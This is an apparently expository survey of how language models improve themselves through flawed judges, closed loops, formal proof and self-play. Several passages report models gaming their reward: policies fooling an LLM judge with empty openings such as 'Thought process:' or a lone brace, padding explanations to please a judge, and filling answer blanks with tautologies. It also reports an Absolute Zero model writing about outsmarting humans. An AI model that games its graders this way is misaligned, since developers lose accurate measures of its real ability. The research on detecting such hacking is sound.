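Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested this in 814 training runs. They used reinforcement learning to teach two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if the grader rejected it, while "I don't know" earned 0.5. The graders included answer keys, other language models and artificial judges with errors the researchers had inserted by hand.

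When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model mostly memorised it for that question. On training questions, the judge that trained a model rewarded that model's wrong answers 34 points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points.

Doubts about a whole kind of question did spread to new questions of that kind. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia. After training, on questions about former capitals that it hadn't trained on, the model refused to answer 98% of those it had previously got right. It could still recall most of these capitals, since it named 94% of them correctly when Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know".

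They also took a grader that accepted as many answers overall as the answer key did, and changed only its verdicts on those 12 answers by hand. With all 12 accepted, the model refused 5% of the former capitals, and with all 12 rejected it refused 90%. The training set had 750 questions, and the loss didn't show in overall accuracy or the overall refusal rate.

Unlike the judge in the blind-spot example, which accepts wrong answers, this one rejects right answers. The evidence comes from short questions and fairly small models, and Yue and Vance leave open whether this also happens in longer writing.

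### Knights and Knaves in a closed loop

In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) asked how far a model can get without an outside judge. They used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which. For example, Ann says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knights". If Ann were a knave, Ben would be a knight, and his statement would make Ann a knight too, a contradiction. So Ann is a knight and Ben is a knave. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, and the number of possible combinations of knights and knaves doubles with each extra person, from 4 for two people to 256 for eight.

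Their closed loop started with only a model and a set of puzzles, with no solutions provided. For each puzzle, the model wrote eight solutions and judged each one 16 times. A solution counted as good if at least 60% of its verdicts were "correct" and as bad if at least 60% were "incorrect". The software discarded the rest.

The model then trained on pairs of one good and one bad solution, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the good solution relative to the bad one. DPO compares the model with a frozen copy of the original. The loss is the one used to train rStar-Math's evaluator, but each solution's score is now the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the model being trained and its probability under the frozen copy. A constant, β, multiplies the difference between the two scores and sets the strength of the preference.

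Qi and colleagues compared four strategies:

- Single-round verification does what has just been described, once.
- Critique and revision lets the model explain what is wrong with a solution and rewrite it. A pair enters the training set when the model judges the old version wrong and the new one right.
- Iterative training repeats the verification round on the same puzzles.
- Curriculum training runs one round on puzzles with two or three people, then another on puzzles with four or five.

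Apart from the second stage of the curriculum, all training used puzzles with two or three people. The tests had two to eight. These are the results for Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with about four billion parameters:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| Single-round verification | 40.7% |
| Critique and revision | 42.2% |
| Iterative training, three rounds | 44.1% |
| Curriculum | 44.8% |
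| One round with true labels | 46.6% |
| Curriculum, true labels in the first stage only | 48.0% |
| Curriculum, true labels in the second stage only | 53.3% |
| Curriculum, true labels in both stages | 53.3% |

Closed-loop training clearly helped, but three rounds of it gained less than one round with true labels. Qi and colleagues put the remaining shortfall at about 8 to 13 points, measured against the 53.3% reached after two stages of training with true labels. This is a hard standard for the one-round methods. With the number of stages held equal, the closed loop was 4 to 9 points behind training with true labels.

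In the last two rows, having true labels in the first stage made no difference to the final score as long as the second stage had them. A developer with few labels might therefore train the model on its own judgements first and save the true labels for the harder puzzles.

The closed-loop scores are also slightly inflated. The 44.1% is the best result from four thresholds tried in the third round, and the others gave 40.4% to 42.6%. Choosing the best threshold requires the true scores, which would not be available in a strict closed loop.

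The small model was a poor judge at the start. Given 50 right and 50 wrong solutions, it accepted 26 of the right ones and 21 of the wrong ones. Since it solved 62% of puzzles with two or three people, by the gap formula about 67% of the accepted solutions would be right, a gain of only five points. After one round of training, it accepted 31 of the right solutions and only 9 of the wrong ones. Yet two more rounds raised its puzzle score by just 3.4 points, so filtering solutions better doesn't guarantee a better model. The share of puzzles it solved at least once in 32 tries stayed at about 78% throughout. Training had made it more reliable on puzzles it could already sometimes solve.

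The 12-billion-parameter version did much better. It started at 47.5% and reached 51.1% with single-round verification and 52.8% with critique and revision, compared with 53.6% for one round with true labels. On puzzles with six to eight people, it matched the version trained on true labels. This is the strongest result for the closed loop, though a second stage with true labels might have widened the difference again, as it did for the smaller model. A one-billion-parameter model improved from 7.8% to 8.4% at best, and three of the four thresholds made it worse.

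The gains were smaller outside the puzzles. Qi and colleagues trained the 4B model on its own judgements of 20,000 samples from a set of reasoning questions, many of which can't be checked automatically. Its score on a 500-problem sample of MATH rose from 75.8% to 77.4%, and its score on grade-school problems stayed about the same. With 40,000 samples, some scores fell. The researchers suspect that the model can't reliably tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one when a question is open-ended, but they say they can't separate this from the effect of training on different kinds of questions.

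The study tests a deliberately minimal set-up that excludes tools, other models and stronger verifiers, and its results are not presented as a ceiling on self-improvement. It leaves open whether the improvement from 4 to 12 billion parameters continues in larger models, and today's leading models are far more capable than any trained in the study.

### Making the judge better

The simplest remedy is to ask the same judge several times and take the majority verdict. As with majority votes on sub-answers, this helps only if the errors differ. When Qi and colleagues took the majority of three verdicts from the 4B model on each of 60 puzzle solutions, accuracy stayed at 60%, apparently because the model repeated its mistakes.

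Voting helps more when it is used to discard low-agreement verdicts. Raising the agreement threshold made the remaining labels more accurate but left fewer training pairs, and at 80% there were too few to help much. The wording of the prompt can matter more than the voting. A 27-billion-parameter model's majority verdicts on the same kind of puzzle ranged from 70% to 92% accurate across four prompts.

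A panel of different judges fails if the judges make the same mistake. Yue and Vance combined five judges by majority vote, and the panel still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve former capitals. The two trained models then refused 85% and 95% of the capitals in that category that they had previously known.

They got better results by having the model vote on answers instead of verdicts. Before training, the model answered each question 32 times. If at least 20 answers agreed, that answer served as the answer key; otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. On average, models trained this way scored within 0.2 points of models trained with the real answer key, and refused only about one in ten of the former capitals. The method did worse on one combination of model and questions, where the model was so overconfident that even answers that 28 of the 32 samples agreed on were wrong more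 often than right. Finding the right cut-off takes some questions with known answers, so this method isn't quite self-contained either.

Critique gives a model more information than a yes-or-no verdict, but revising in response to it can also make correct answers wrong. In a sample of 100 solutions, one revision by Gemma 3 4B corrected 27 wrong solutions and broke 12 correct ones, raising the number correct from 59 to 74. The one-billion-parameter model broke almost as many solutions as it corrected.

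Training can directly improve a model's ability to judge solutions. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, compared models trained only to solve mathematics problems with models trained only to mark their own solutions as right or wrong. Training the smallest model to solve problems barely changed its score at judging another model's solutions, from 45.6% to 46.0%, while training it to mark raised that score to 62.3%. The models trained only to mark also became about as good at solving problems as those trained to solve them. The seven-billion-parameter model averaged 38.4% when trained to mark and 38.9% when trained to solve, and the version trained to mark used about a quarter as many tokens.

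Right-or-wrong labels don't show a judge where a solution fails. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, get around this by using a model's greater skill when it can see the correct solution. Their method works as follows:

1. The model attempts a problem.
2. One copy, the teacher, sees the attempt and a reference solution, and comments on the errors.
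3. Another copy, the student, comments on the same attempt without the reference.
4. Training moves the student's token probabilities toward the teacher's, and adds a reward for the correct verdict.

After training, the student can judge new attempts without a reference. Wu and Raghunathan tested the trained judge in a loop where the model Qwen3-8B revised its solution up to 20 times in response to feedback. On mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B had solved in fewer than 20% of earlier tries, the final score was 27.4% with the trained judge and 20.6% with the untrained one. On the hardest science questions, accuracy was 1.5% with no judge, 2.1% with the untrained judge and 21.0% with the trained one. A model about 30 times larger scored 8.0% on the same questions without a judge.

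The trained judge also helped to train the solver. Wu and Raghunathan took a solver that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning and trained it to revise its work using the judge's comments. Its first-attempt accuracy on the hard mathematics problems also rose, from 36.7% to 47.7% when tested without a judge, while more ordinary training gave no gain. However, much of this improvement came from practice with feedback of any kind. On both sets of hard problems together, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 31.2% with the trained judge's comments and to 29.8% with the solver's own.

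None of this is a closed loop. The judge learned from reference solutions, and the solver's reward came from known final answers.

### Training hard against a learned judge

Filtering selects from what a model already writes, while reinforcement learning against a judge changes the policy at every step toward whatever the judge rewards. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise, and defines reward hacking as training that raises the bias while true quality stays flat or falls. By that definition, the blind-spot example becomes reward hacking in its fourth round.

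*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a policy that ended up writing only empty openings such as "Thought process:" or "Solution". The judge, a 72-billion-parameter model, kept marking them correct even though it was given the reference solution.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predicted which flaws in a judge a policy would find. They multiplied how often the policy produces a pattern before training by how often the judge wrongly accepts it, and called the product the pattern's exposure. A pattern produced 1% of the time and accepted 75% of the time has an exposure of 0.0075. Their policy wrote 256 answers per training step, so such a pattern would earn an average of 1.92 rewards per step. In the main runs, the policy never exploited a pattern with an exposure below 0.0075.

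A small model was trained on mathematics problems in 36 main runs with seven judges, and it learned to exploit the judge in 12 of them. In all 12, the pattern it exploited first was the one with the highest exposure. Choosing by the judge's error rate alone would have identified that pattern in only six of the 12.

Exploitation happened only on hard problems. The training method weights each answer by how its score compares with the others in its group, as DeepSeek's did for R1. A trick that is the only accepted answer in a group of eight gets a weight of about 2.5, whereas each accepted answer gets only about 0.5 if the judge accepts six of the eight. Training therefore reinforces cheating most on the problems a model can't yet solve, which are also the ones a developer most wants it to learn from.

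Lyu, Zhao and Qin had planted the patterns by mixing them into the model's earlier fine-tuning. Without this step, the model almost never produced them, and the control runs showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The study is therefore good evidence about which flaw a policy exploits first, but weak evidence about how soon an ordinary model would find one.

High accuracy in ordinary tests did not prevent the policy from exploiting a judge. One judge was 97.9% accurate in these tests, and the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. Another was 93.3% accurate, and the policy exploited it in one of three runs. The more accurate judge accepted a lone opening brace as a correct answer on 63% of problems, and the other did so on 13%. Ordinary tests contain few such answers, but a policy in training can produce many of them if the judge rewards them.

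Estimates of a judge's accuracy can also be unreliable. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers tuned a judge until it agreed with human labels on 80% of a small sample, but it agreed on only 51.9% of the full set. The program optimising against this judge learned to fill its explanations with words that the judge scored highly, which raised the score without adding anything useful.

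Repairs may be needed for as long as training continues. In four further runs, Lyu, Zhao and Qin blocked one pattern with a fixed rule, and each time the policy began exploiting another. In three of the four runs, exposure had correctly predicted which pattern that would be.

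## Problems the model sets itself, checked by a program

On problems that fixed rules can check, training against those rules avoids the main trouble with learned judges, which is that a policy can learn to fool them. A proof checker never accepts "Thought process:" as a proof, however often the policy writes it. But the loop needs new checkable problems as the model improves, because the old ones become too easy to learn from.

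Group-based training like DeepSeek's learns only from problems on which some of the sampled answers are right and some are wrong. With eight answers per problem, each independently right with probability p, the chance of such a mixed group is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

This comes to 99% when p is 50%, 34% when p is 95% and 8% when p is 99%. On a fixed set of problems, most of the computation eventually goes to questions the model has already mastered. The chance is also 8% when p is 1%, so problems that are far too hard are just as useless.

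In Go self-play, the opponent gets stronger along with the player, but a mathematics problem doesn't get harder as the model improves. To keep the model improving, researchers have to find new problems that are just beyond its ability and that a program can check, or train a model to find them.

### AlphaProof

DeepMind's AlphaProof is the closest counterpart to AlphaZero that starts from a language model. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language whose compiler checks every step of a proof. A Lean proof is a series of commands called tactics. After each tactic, Lean lists the goals that remain, and the proof is finished when none are left. For example, if the goal is to show that n + 0 = n for every natural number n, the induction tactic replaces it with two goals, 0 + 0 = 0 and (n + 1) + 0 = n + 1, and the proof of the second may assume that n + 0 = n.

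People have written far less mathematics in Lean than in ordinary language, which had limited earlier attempts to train models on it. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how the company got round the shortage:

1. A version of Gemini, fine-tuned for translation, turned about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean statements. Nature Asia (2025) puts the number of statements at 80 million, which would be about 80 for each original problem.
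2. AlphaProof searched for a proof or a disproof of each statement.
3. Each proof that Lean accepted went into training, which prepared the model for harder statements.

Allowing disproofs is useful because an automatic translator makes mistakes, and a mistranslated theorem is often false. The model can still practise on a false statement by refuting it, so translation errors do little harm in training, though they matter when somebody wants the answer to the original question.

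The search is a form of MCTS in which each node is a proof state and each branch is a tactic. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), DeepMind first trained the model to imitate steps from human-written proof libraries, which gave it a starting point for choosing tactics. In this respect AlphaProof resembles the original AlphaGo more than AlphaGo Zero.

When a tactic splits a goal in two, both halves must be proved, and the search works first on the one with the worse value estimate. In the induction example, 0 + 0 = 0 takes one step, so if the other goal seemed to need a dozen, the search would start with that one. If the harder goal turned out to be unprovable, induction would be the wrong tactic, and any time spent on the easier goal would have been wasted.

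In July 2024, AlphaProof and a separate geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, attempted that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. People translated the six problems into formal language. AlphaProof solved three of them, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and neither program solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours, but the programs took up to three days on some problems, though they finished one within minutes.

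AlphaProof used part of that time for more training. It generated variations of each contest problem, proved the ones it could, and learned from those proofs until it could solve the original. LADDER later applied the same idea to integrals.

### Formal provers in late 2026

The Olympiad result is now mainly of historical interest. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) gave general-purpose language models a simple way to work with Lean. The model edits a proof file, reads Lean's error messages and submits the file to a separate validator. If the validator rejects it, another model call summarises what the attempt established, and the prover continues from that summary. Successful attempts went through up to 1,123 summaries or ran for up to 95 hours.

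| Test | Model | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench, undergraduate competition problems | GPT-5.5 | 670 of 672 |
| FATE-X, algebra at doctoral level or beyond | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90 of 100 |
| Research conjectures with known solutions | GPT-5.6 Sol | 78 of 100 |
| FormalQualBench, theorems at the level of doctoral exams | GPT-5.6 Sol | 14 of 23 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 6 |
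| Conjectures listed as open | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 of 236 |

The Olympiad problems cost about $8 each. According to *Numina Fuse* (2026), several other systems had reported solving all 672 PutnamBench problems by the end of September. AlphaProof had scored 50 on the research conjectures with known solutions. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model with downloadable weights, matched that score in Moalla and colleagues' set-up with an estimated spending limit of under $0.30 per problem.

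DeepMind's own work shows the same shift. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro writes the proofs and can call AlphaProof to fill in missing parts. The system solved 9 of 353 open problems from a catalogue of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. A basic version with only Gemini and Lean could solve the same nine, but it cost more on the harder ones.

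Specialised systems still have some advantages. With Claude Opus 4.7, one such system proved a result in group theory in just over three hours after splitting the theorem into a 32-part plan. Eleven attempts by h1 with the same model failed, at a total cost of $6,000. GPT-5.6 Sol later proved the result in h1 without such a plan.

None of these runs retrained the model, so they used amplification with an exact checker but no distillation. Self-generated proofs may well have played a part in training the underlying models, but little about this is public. DeepMind did not describe AlphaProof's method in *Nature* until November 2025, sixteen months after the Olympiad. Moalla and colleagues compared systems by price because companies with closed models rarely disclose enough to measure the computation used. The researchers also had to infer which model DeepMind's latest prover uses. The scores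 therefore show that general models have become very good at formal proof, but not how much of that skill came from a loop like AlphaProof's.

### When the formal statement is wrong

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but it can't check that the statement means what the mathematician had in mind. For example, the claim that (n − 1) + 1 = n for every natural number n is obvious on paper but false in Lean, where subtraction on natural numbers never goes below zero. When n = 0, Lean evaluates 0 − 1 as 0, so the left-hand side is 1.

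Errors of this kind occur in serious work. h1 produced a short disproof of a version of the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about which shapes count as spheres. The Lean version omitted the requirement that any two distinct points have non-overlapping neighbourhoods, and a space without that property met all the other conditions and provided a counterexample. In another case, the formal statement required a single number as the answer, but the correct answer depends on N.

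Some problems ask for a value as well as a proof, and the file has a blank for the value. If the model may put any expression there, it can answer "what is the largest possible size?" with "the largest possible size" and then prove that the two are equal. Moalla and colleagues don't count such proofs.

A disproof may expose a bad translation that makes the statement false, and a suspiciously quick proof may expose one that makes it much easier. Neither sign appears when the translation yields a different problem of similar difficulty. Tsoukalas and colleagues' system proved the real-valued version of a problem from a list of open problems kept by the mathematician Ben Green. Green then explained that the intended problem allowed complex values. Numerical work suggested a counterexample to the complex-valued version, and the system proved that it was one.

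To reduce the risk of mistranslation when Gemini translated 492 open questions about integer sequences, Tsoukalas and colleagues required the prover to show first that each formal definition gave the correct opening terms. This catches many mistakes, but not all. For example, if n points on a circle are joined by straight lines, the greatest number of regions inside the circle is 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 for one to five points. A translation that defined the sequence as powers of two would match those five terms, but the sixth is 31. People still had to review the results by hand, and they accepted 44 of the proofs as answers to the original open questions.

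A trained model can also score how closely a formal statement matches its original. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *From Solvers to Research* that such a score may save reviewers time but doesn't establish that the two mean the same thing. Using the score also means relying on a learned judge again, this time to check the question instead of the answer.

### Absolute Zero

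One way to avoid translation is to have the model invent its own problems. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a single model invent short Python programs and solve puzzles about them. "Zero" means that this training used no existing problems, though the model had already learned from a great deal of human text and code.

Each puzzle has a program, an input and an output. Suppose the program adds up the even numbers in a list, the input is [3, 4, 8] and the output is 12. The model practises three kinds of question:

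- Deduction: given the program and the input, work out the output.
- Abduction: given the program and the output, find an input that produces it. Any such input counts, so [12] would do.
- Induction: given several inputs and outputs, write the program. Hidden examples test whether the new program really follows the rule.

A Python interpreter runs every proposed program, discards those that crash or give different results on a second run, and checks the solutions. The correct output is defined as whatever the program returns, so there is no separate intended answer that it could fail to match.

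The same model earns a reward for proposing problems. It attempts each new problem several times. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise.

Two successes in eight tries give a reward of 0.75, and seven give 0.125.

The formula rewards fairly hard problems most. With eight tries and a true success rate of p, the proposer's expected reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸. The table compares this with the chance that eight tries include both successes and failures.

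| True success rate | Proposer's expected reward | Chance of a mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.29 | 34% |
| 25% | 0.65 | 90% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 99% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 90% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 34% |

The expected reward is highest at a success rate of about 26%, while the solver gets the most usable groups at 50%. Setting harder problems may be sensible if the solver keeps improving, since problems that are hard for it now will become moderately difficult.

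Training started from one trivial program that returns its input unchanged. The best seven-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, improved from an average of 56.6% to 61.6% on three coding tests. Its average on six mathematics tests rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although it had practised no mathematics problems. Larger models gained more, from 5.7 points at three billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. Some of the mathematics gain may come from learning to finish an answer in the right format, as in Molfetta and colleagues' control experiment with simple games.

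When Zhao and colleagues trained the solver but not the proposer, the average score fell by only 1.4 points. Most of the benefit apparently didn't require training the proposer, at least over a run of this length.

While planning a new puzzle, a version based on Llama-3.1-8B wrote that the aim was to outsmart "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", which the researchers called an "uh-oh moment". This is weak evidence that the model had acquired any such goal, because it is one passage from a small model instructed to write difficult problems, and boasts like it are common in human writing. But the interpreter checks only the programs and answers, so nothing in the loop discouraged the model from writing this way.

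### Setting problems without an exact checker

Most questions have no interpreter to settle them. R-Zero, which Huang, Yu and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the proposer and solver but takes the solver's most common answer as the correct one. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, note that it trains two separate copies of the starting model, whereas Absolute Zero uses one model for both roles. If a is the share of the solver's answers that agree with the most common one, the proposer's main reward is

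r = 1 − 2 × |a − ½|.

A question gets a reward of 1 if half the answers agree and 0.2 if 90% agree. Without a checker, this reward doesn't distinguish hard questions from ambiguous ones, because both produce disagreement.

The reward also leads the proposer toward questions on which a majority vote is least reliable. Huang and colleagues found that the solver still improved on mathematics tests, but the share of its majority answers that a stronger model judged correct fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third.

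Language Self-Play, by Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), extends the idea to ordinary instructions such as requests for advice. One model acts as both the proposer, which writes the instructions, and the solver, which answers them. A learned reward model scores the answers, and the proposer gets a higher reward when the solver scores lower. This rule doesn't require the instructions to be sensible, so the researchers added a score that the model itself gives for the quality of the whole exchange. Without that score the game could degenerate, and with one reward model the solver began answering most requests in Python, whether or not that was useful.

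Training without outside answers can still work for a while. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Self-Improvement Paradox*, had a model write its own mathematics questions, removed near-duplicates and used majority votes as answers. Fine-tuning on this data improved the model's reasoning and preserved its general performance. As in Yue and Vance's experiment with majority answers, though, the method has no way to correct a majority answer that is wrong.

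### SPADE's programmable environments

SPADE lets the proposer create tasks with many steps, such as using software tools, as well as single questions. The same model designs environments as Python programs and then acts in them. In reinforcement learning, an environment is a task that responds to what the model does. Each program has one function that starts the task and another that takes the model's latest move and returns the new situation and any reward. A word-guessing game, for instance, would reply to each guess by marking which letters were right.

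Environments have become a serious expense. Liu and colleagues cite reports that major laboratories have considered spending more than $1 billion a year on them. A fixed collection of environments, whether made by people or programs, also stops being useful once the model has learned what it contains.

With each environment the designer writes a hint, such as part of a solution. The model then tries the task with and without the hint, and the designer's reward is the difference:

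r = average result with the hint − average result without it.

If the model succeeds 70% of the time with the hint and 20% without, the designer's reward is the difference, 0.5. The reward is zero for an impossible task, where the hint doesn't help, and for an easy one, where the model doesn't need it. This is better than measuring difficulty alone, because the hint shows that a solution is within reach. But a useless task can still get a high reward. A game of guessing a random six-digit number, with the number as the hint, would score close to one and teach the model nothing.

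With a 30-billion-parameter model, SPADE scored an average of 5.3 points higher than the strongest fixed-environment method across eight tests of mathematics, science, coding and reasoning. In a separate tool-use setup, it gained 5.7 points on one test and 13.9 on another.

The designer works from documents sampled from a large collection of ordinary text and keeps a memory of earlier environments. Both additions proved important. Liu and colleagues argue that without outside material such as these documents, a model playing both roles can't set challenges beyond its own knowledge and tends to amplify its own mistakes.

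Python executes these environments exactly, but the model wrote the scoring rules, so it is again unclear what the score really measures. As a short illustration, Liu and colleagues print a word-guessing game that allows six guesses and has a list of only four words. A model that memorised the list would win every time without using the feedback about letters. It would earn the reward under the program's rules even though it hadn't learned to deduce anything.

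### Starting from random weights

All of these systems begin with a model trained on a large amount of human writing. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with two small networks whose parameters are random. One, the generator, writes programs in a minimal language with eight basic instructions and ten shortcuts. A simulated computer runs each program and produces a string of bytes, the units in which computers store text, images and sound. The other network, the learner, is trained to predict the next byte. Every possible program runs without an error, so even a random generator produces something to learn from.

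Rewarding the generator for strings that are hard to predict would fail, because random bytes are the hardest of all. Cowsik and colleagues instead reward strings that extend what the learner has recently been learning. In round e, with learner parameters θ_e, the reward for a string y is

r = | ∇L(y; θ_e) · P(θ_{e/2} − θ_e) |.

Here L is the learner's prediction loss, and ∇L is the direction of parameter change that raises that loss fastest. The term in brackets is how far the parameters have moved since the run was half as long, and P rescales each parameter as the training software does. For example, if we ignore P and the learner has just two parameters, which have changed by (0.5, −0.3), a string with gradient (0.2, −0.1) scores 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.13. A string with gradient (0.1, 0.2) scores 0.01, because learning it would move the parameters in an almost unrelated direction. A string that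 the learner has mastered has a gradient near zero and scores almost nothing.

The generator found programs for recognisable mathematical sequences. By round 512 it had found one that produced Fibonacci numbers, which random sampling would have needed more than 53,000 rounds on average to find. The learner also learned new tasks, such as reversing a string, from examples in its input without further training.

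The main test was whether the learner got better at predicting natural data, which it had never trained on. Cowsik and colleagues fitted the loss to

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α),

where C is the amount of computation and E is a floor that no amount of it removes. On web text, α was 0.123. At that rate, each tenfold increase in computation cuts the part of the loss above the floor by about 25%, and halving it takes about 280 times the computation. Earlier studies of models trained directly on text had found values of 0.048 to 0.099, so the rate of improvement is at least comparable. For computer code, it was lower than in earlier work (0.116 against 0.17).

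Learners can improve at a similar rate but reach different levels. In tests of different rewards, learners with one million parameters had a loss on web text of 5.34 bits per byte, even after averaging the predictions of four of them. At that loss, the averaged predictions typically gave the correct next byte a probability of about 1 in 40. Uniform guessing among the 256 possible bytes gives a loss of 8 bits, and predicting from a table of how often each character occurs in English would give less than 5. Ordinary language models reach about 1 bit or less. The largest learners in the study did better than the small ones, but all had fewer than 25 million parameters, and the results give no evidence that any of them could write a sentence.

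The gain over random programs was large, but the reward explains only part of it. The small learners' loss on text was 7.75 with programs drawn at random. When Cowsik and colleagues kept the generator but shuffled the rewards among its programs, the loss was 5.96, so about three quarters of the improvement remained. A hand-designed generator of artificial grammars transferred better than self-play to text and code, but worse to images, music and speech.

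More computation alone can't close the gap to a language model. Cowsik and colleagues distinguish general patterns, such as repetition and nesting, from facts about a particular world. Self-play can generate such patterns without limit, but it can't reveal which sounds English speakers use for "dog" or what happened in 1789. The floor E includes the loss from not knowing such facts.

They therefore see the method mainly as an experiment, and possibly as a preparation for ordinary training. When a 24-million-parameter model began with self-play and then trained on recorded sounds, it needed 320 million tokens to level off, compared with 496 million from a random start. For images, it needed 421 million compared with 588 million. By the end of training, the self-play model had lost most of its lead in accuracy, and the comparison leaves out the computation spent on self-play.

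## Where the improvement comes from

Most of the loops described so far made models better, despite a common objection that training a model on its own writing can't teach it anything because everything it writes comes from the model. Cowsik and colleagues made the narrower point that self-play can't reveal what happened in 1789.

### The data processing inequality

A theorem from information theory seems to support the objection. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X, on average. Suppose somebody computes Z from Y alone, perhaps with the help of random numbers that have nothing to do with X. The data processing inequality then states that

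I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

The text a model writes can't contain more information about the world than its training set did, no matter how much it writes. For example, if nobody recorded how a coin landed, the model's text will contain no information about the result.

The inequality applies only if Z depends only on Y and chance. A checker that uses information from outside the training set breaks this condition. A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most 0.72 bits on average when the model is right 20% of the time, and at most 0.08 bits when it is right 1% of the time. People can also add information. Gwern's *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* (2025) gives the example of a person who selects one output from 1,024, which adds at most 10 bits (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

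The inequality also doesn't account for the work needed to extract information. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, so listing them adds zero bits, but the list saves the reader the work of finding them. Mutual information measures what a reader with unlimited time could work out, and no model has unlimited time. So computation alone can't produce new facts about the world, but it can make much better use of what the training data already implies.

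### Go and the gender of French nouns

Gwern had made this distinction in 2022, in replies to harsimony. The rules of Go settle which moves win, so a program that can run the rules needs no further information, only computation. French is different. The word for "table" is feminine and the word for "desk" is masculine, by convention, and no amount of thinking will reveal this to a model that had no hint of it in training. (Some word endings give a clue, but a model has to learn that from French text too.)

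Many tasks need a little outside information and a lot of computation. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learns the rules of a game from experience and then trains using its own model of them. Gwern imagines a Go program that isn't given the number of points White gets for moving second. It could train with both 6.5 and 7.5 points, then receive the correct value when a game starts.

Gwern also discusses a case where practice seems to add no new ability. OpenAI researchers had a large version of GPT-3 translate French sentences and fine-tuned a small version on the results. The small model became much better at translation, although simple sentences contain very little information about French. In Gwern's view, the small model could already translate, but a piece of French text did not make clear which of many possible tasks to perform, and fine-tuning resolved this ambiguity. On this view,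 the fine-tuning is "a trick that only works once", because no further ability remains to be brought out.

The 2025 essay adds that text can contain the results of computation it doesn't show. A model trained on games by the chess engine Stockfish can learn to play fast chess fairly well without searching. Those games contain no information beyond the rules of chess, but they save the model an enormous amount of calculation. Distilling a search, as AlphaGo Zero does, saves calculation in the same way.

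### When the majority is right

Gwern gives majority voting as an example of the one-time gain. A model answers a question 20 times, gives the same answer 11 times, and then trains on that answer as if it were true.

Suppose every question has one tempting wrong answer. The model answers correctly 60% of the time on 70% of the questions, and 40% of the time on the other 30%. It answers each question 21 times, and retraining then makes it give the answer that came up most often.

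| Rounds of retraining | Accuracy where the right answer was more common | Accuracy where the wrong answer was more common | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 54% |
| 1 | 83% | 17% | 63% |
| 2 | almost 100% | almost 0% | 70% |

Further rounds change nothing. Accuracy cannot exceed the share of questions on which the most common answer was right at the start. If that share had been 50%, overall accuracy would have started at 50% and stayed there, because gains on some questions would have cancelled losses on the others.

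The gain is real, but retraining also makes the model less likely to find a right answer within ten tries. Before retraining, ten tries would have included a right answer to 99.8% of the questions. After two rounds, the figure is only about 70%, because the model now gives the same wrong answer to the rest almost every time.

### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, offer a formal account of such gains. They assume a base model π_base and a self-reward r_self(y | x), which scores a response y to a prompt x using nothing but the model itself. Sharpening is any training that moves probability toward responses with a high self-reward. A perfectly sharpened model would always give

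y*(x) = the response y with the highest r_self(y | x).

Majority voting fits this description if the self-reward of a response is the total probability of all responses that end in the same answer. For their theorems, Huang and colleagues use something simpler, the log probability of the whole response:

r_self(y | x) = log π_base(y | x).

The aim is then to find the base model's most probable response, but choosing the most probable token at each step can miss it. Suppose responses have two tokens, and the model starts with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. Five tokens are equally likely after A, so each response starting with A has a probability of 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%. One token has a probability of 90% after B, so that response has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 36%. Choosing the most probable token at each step would start with A and produce a response with a probability of only 12%.

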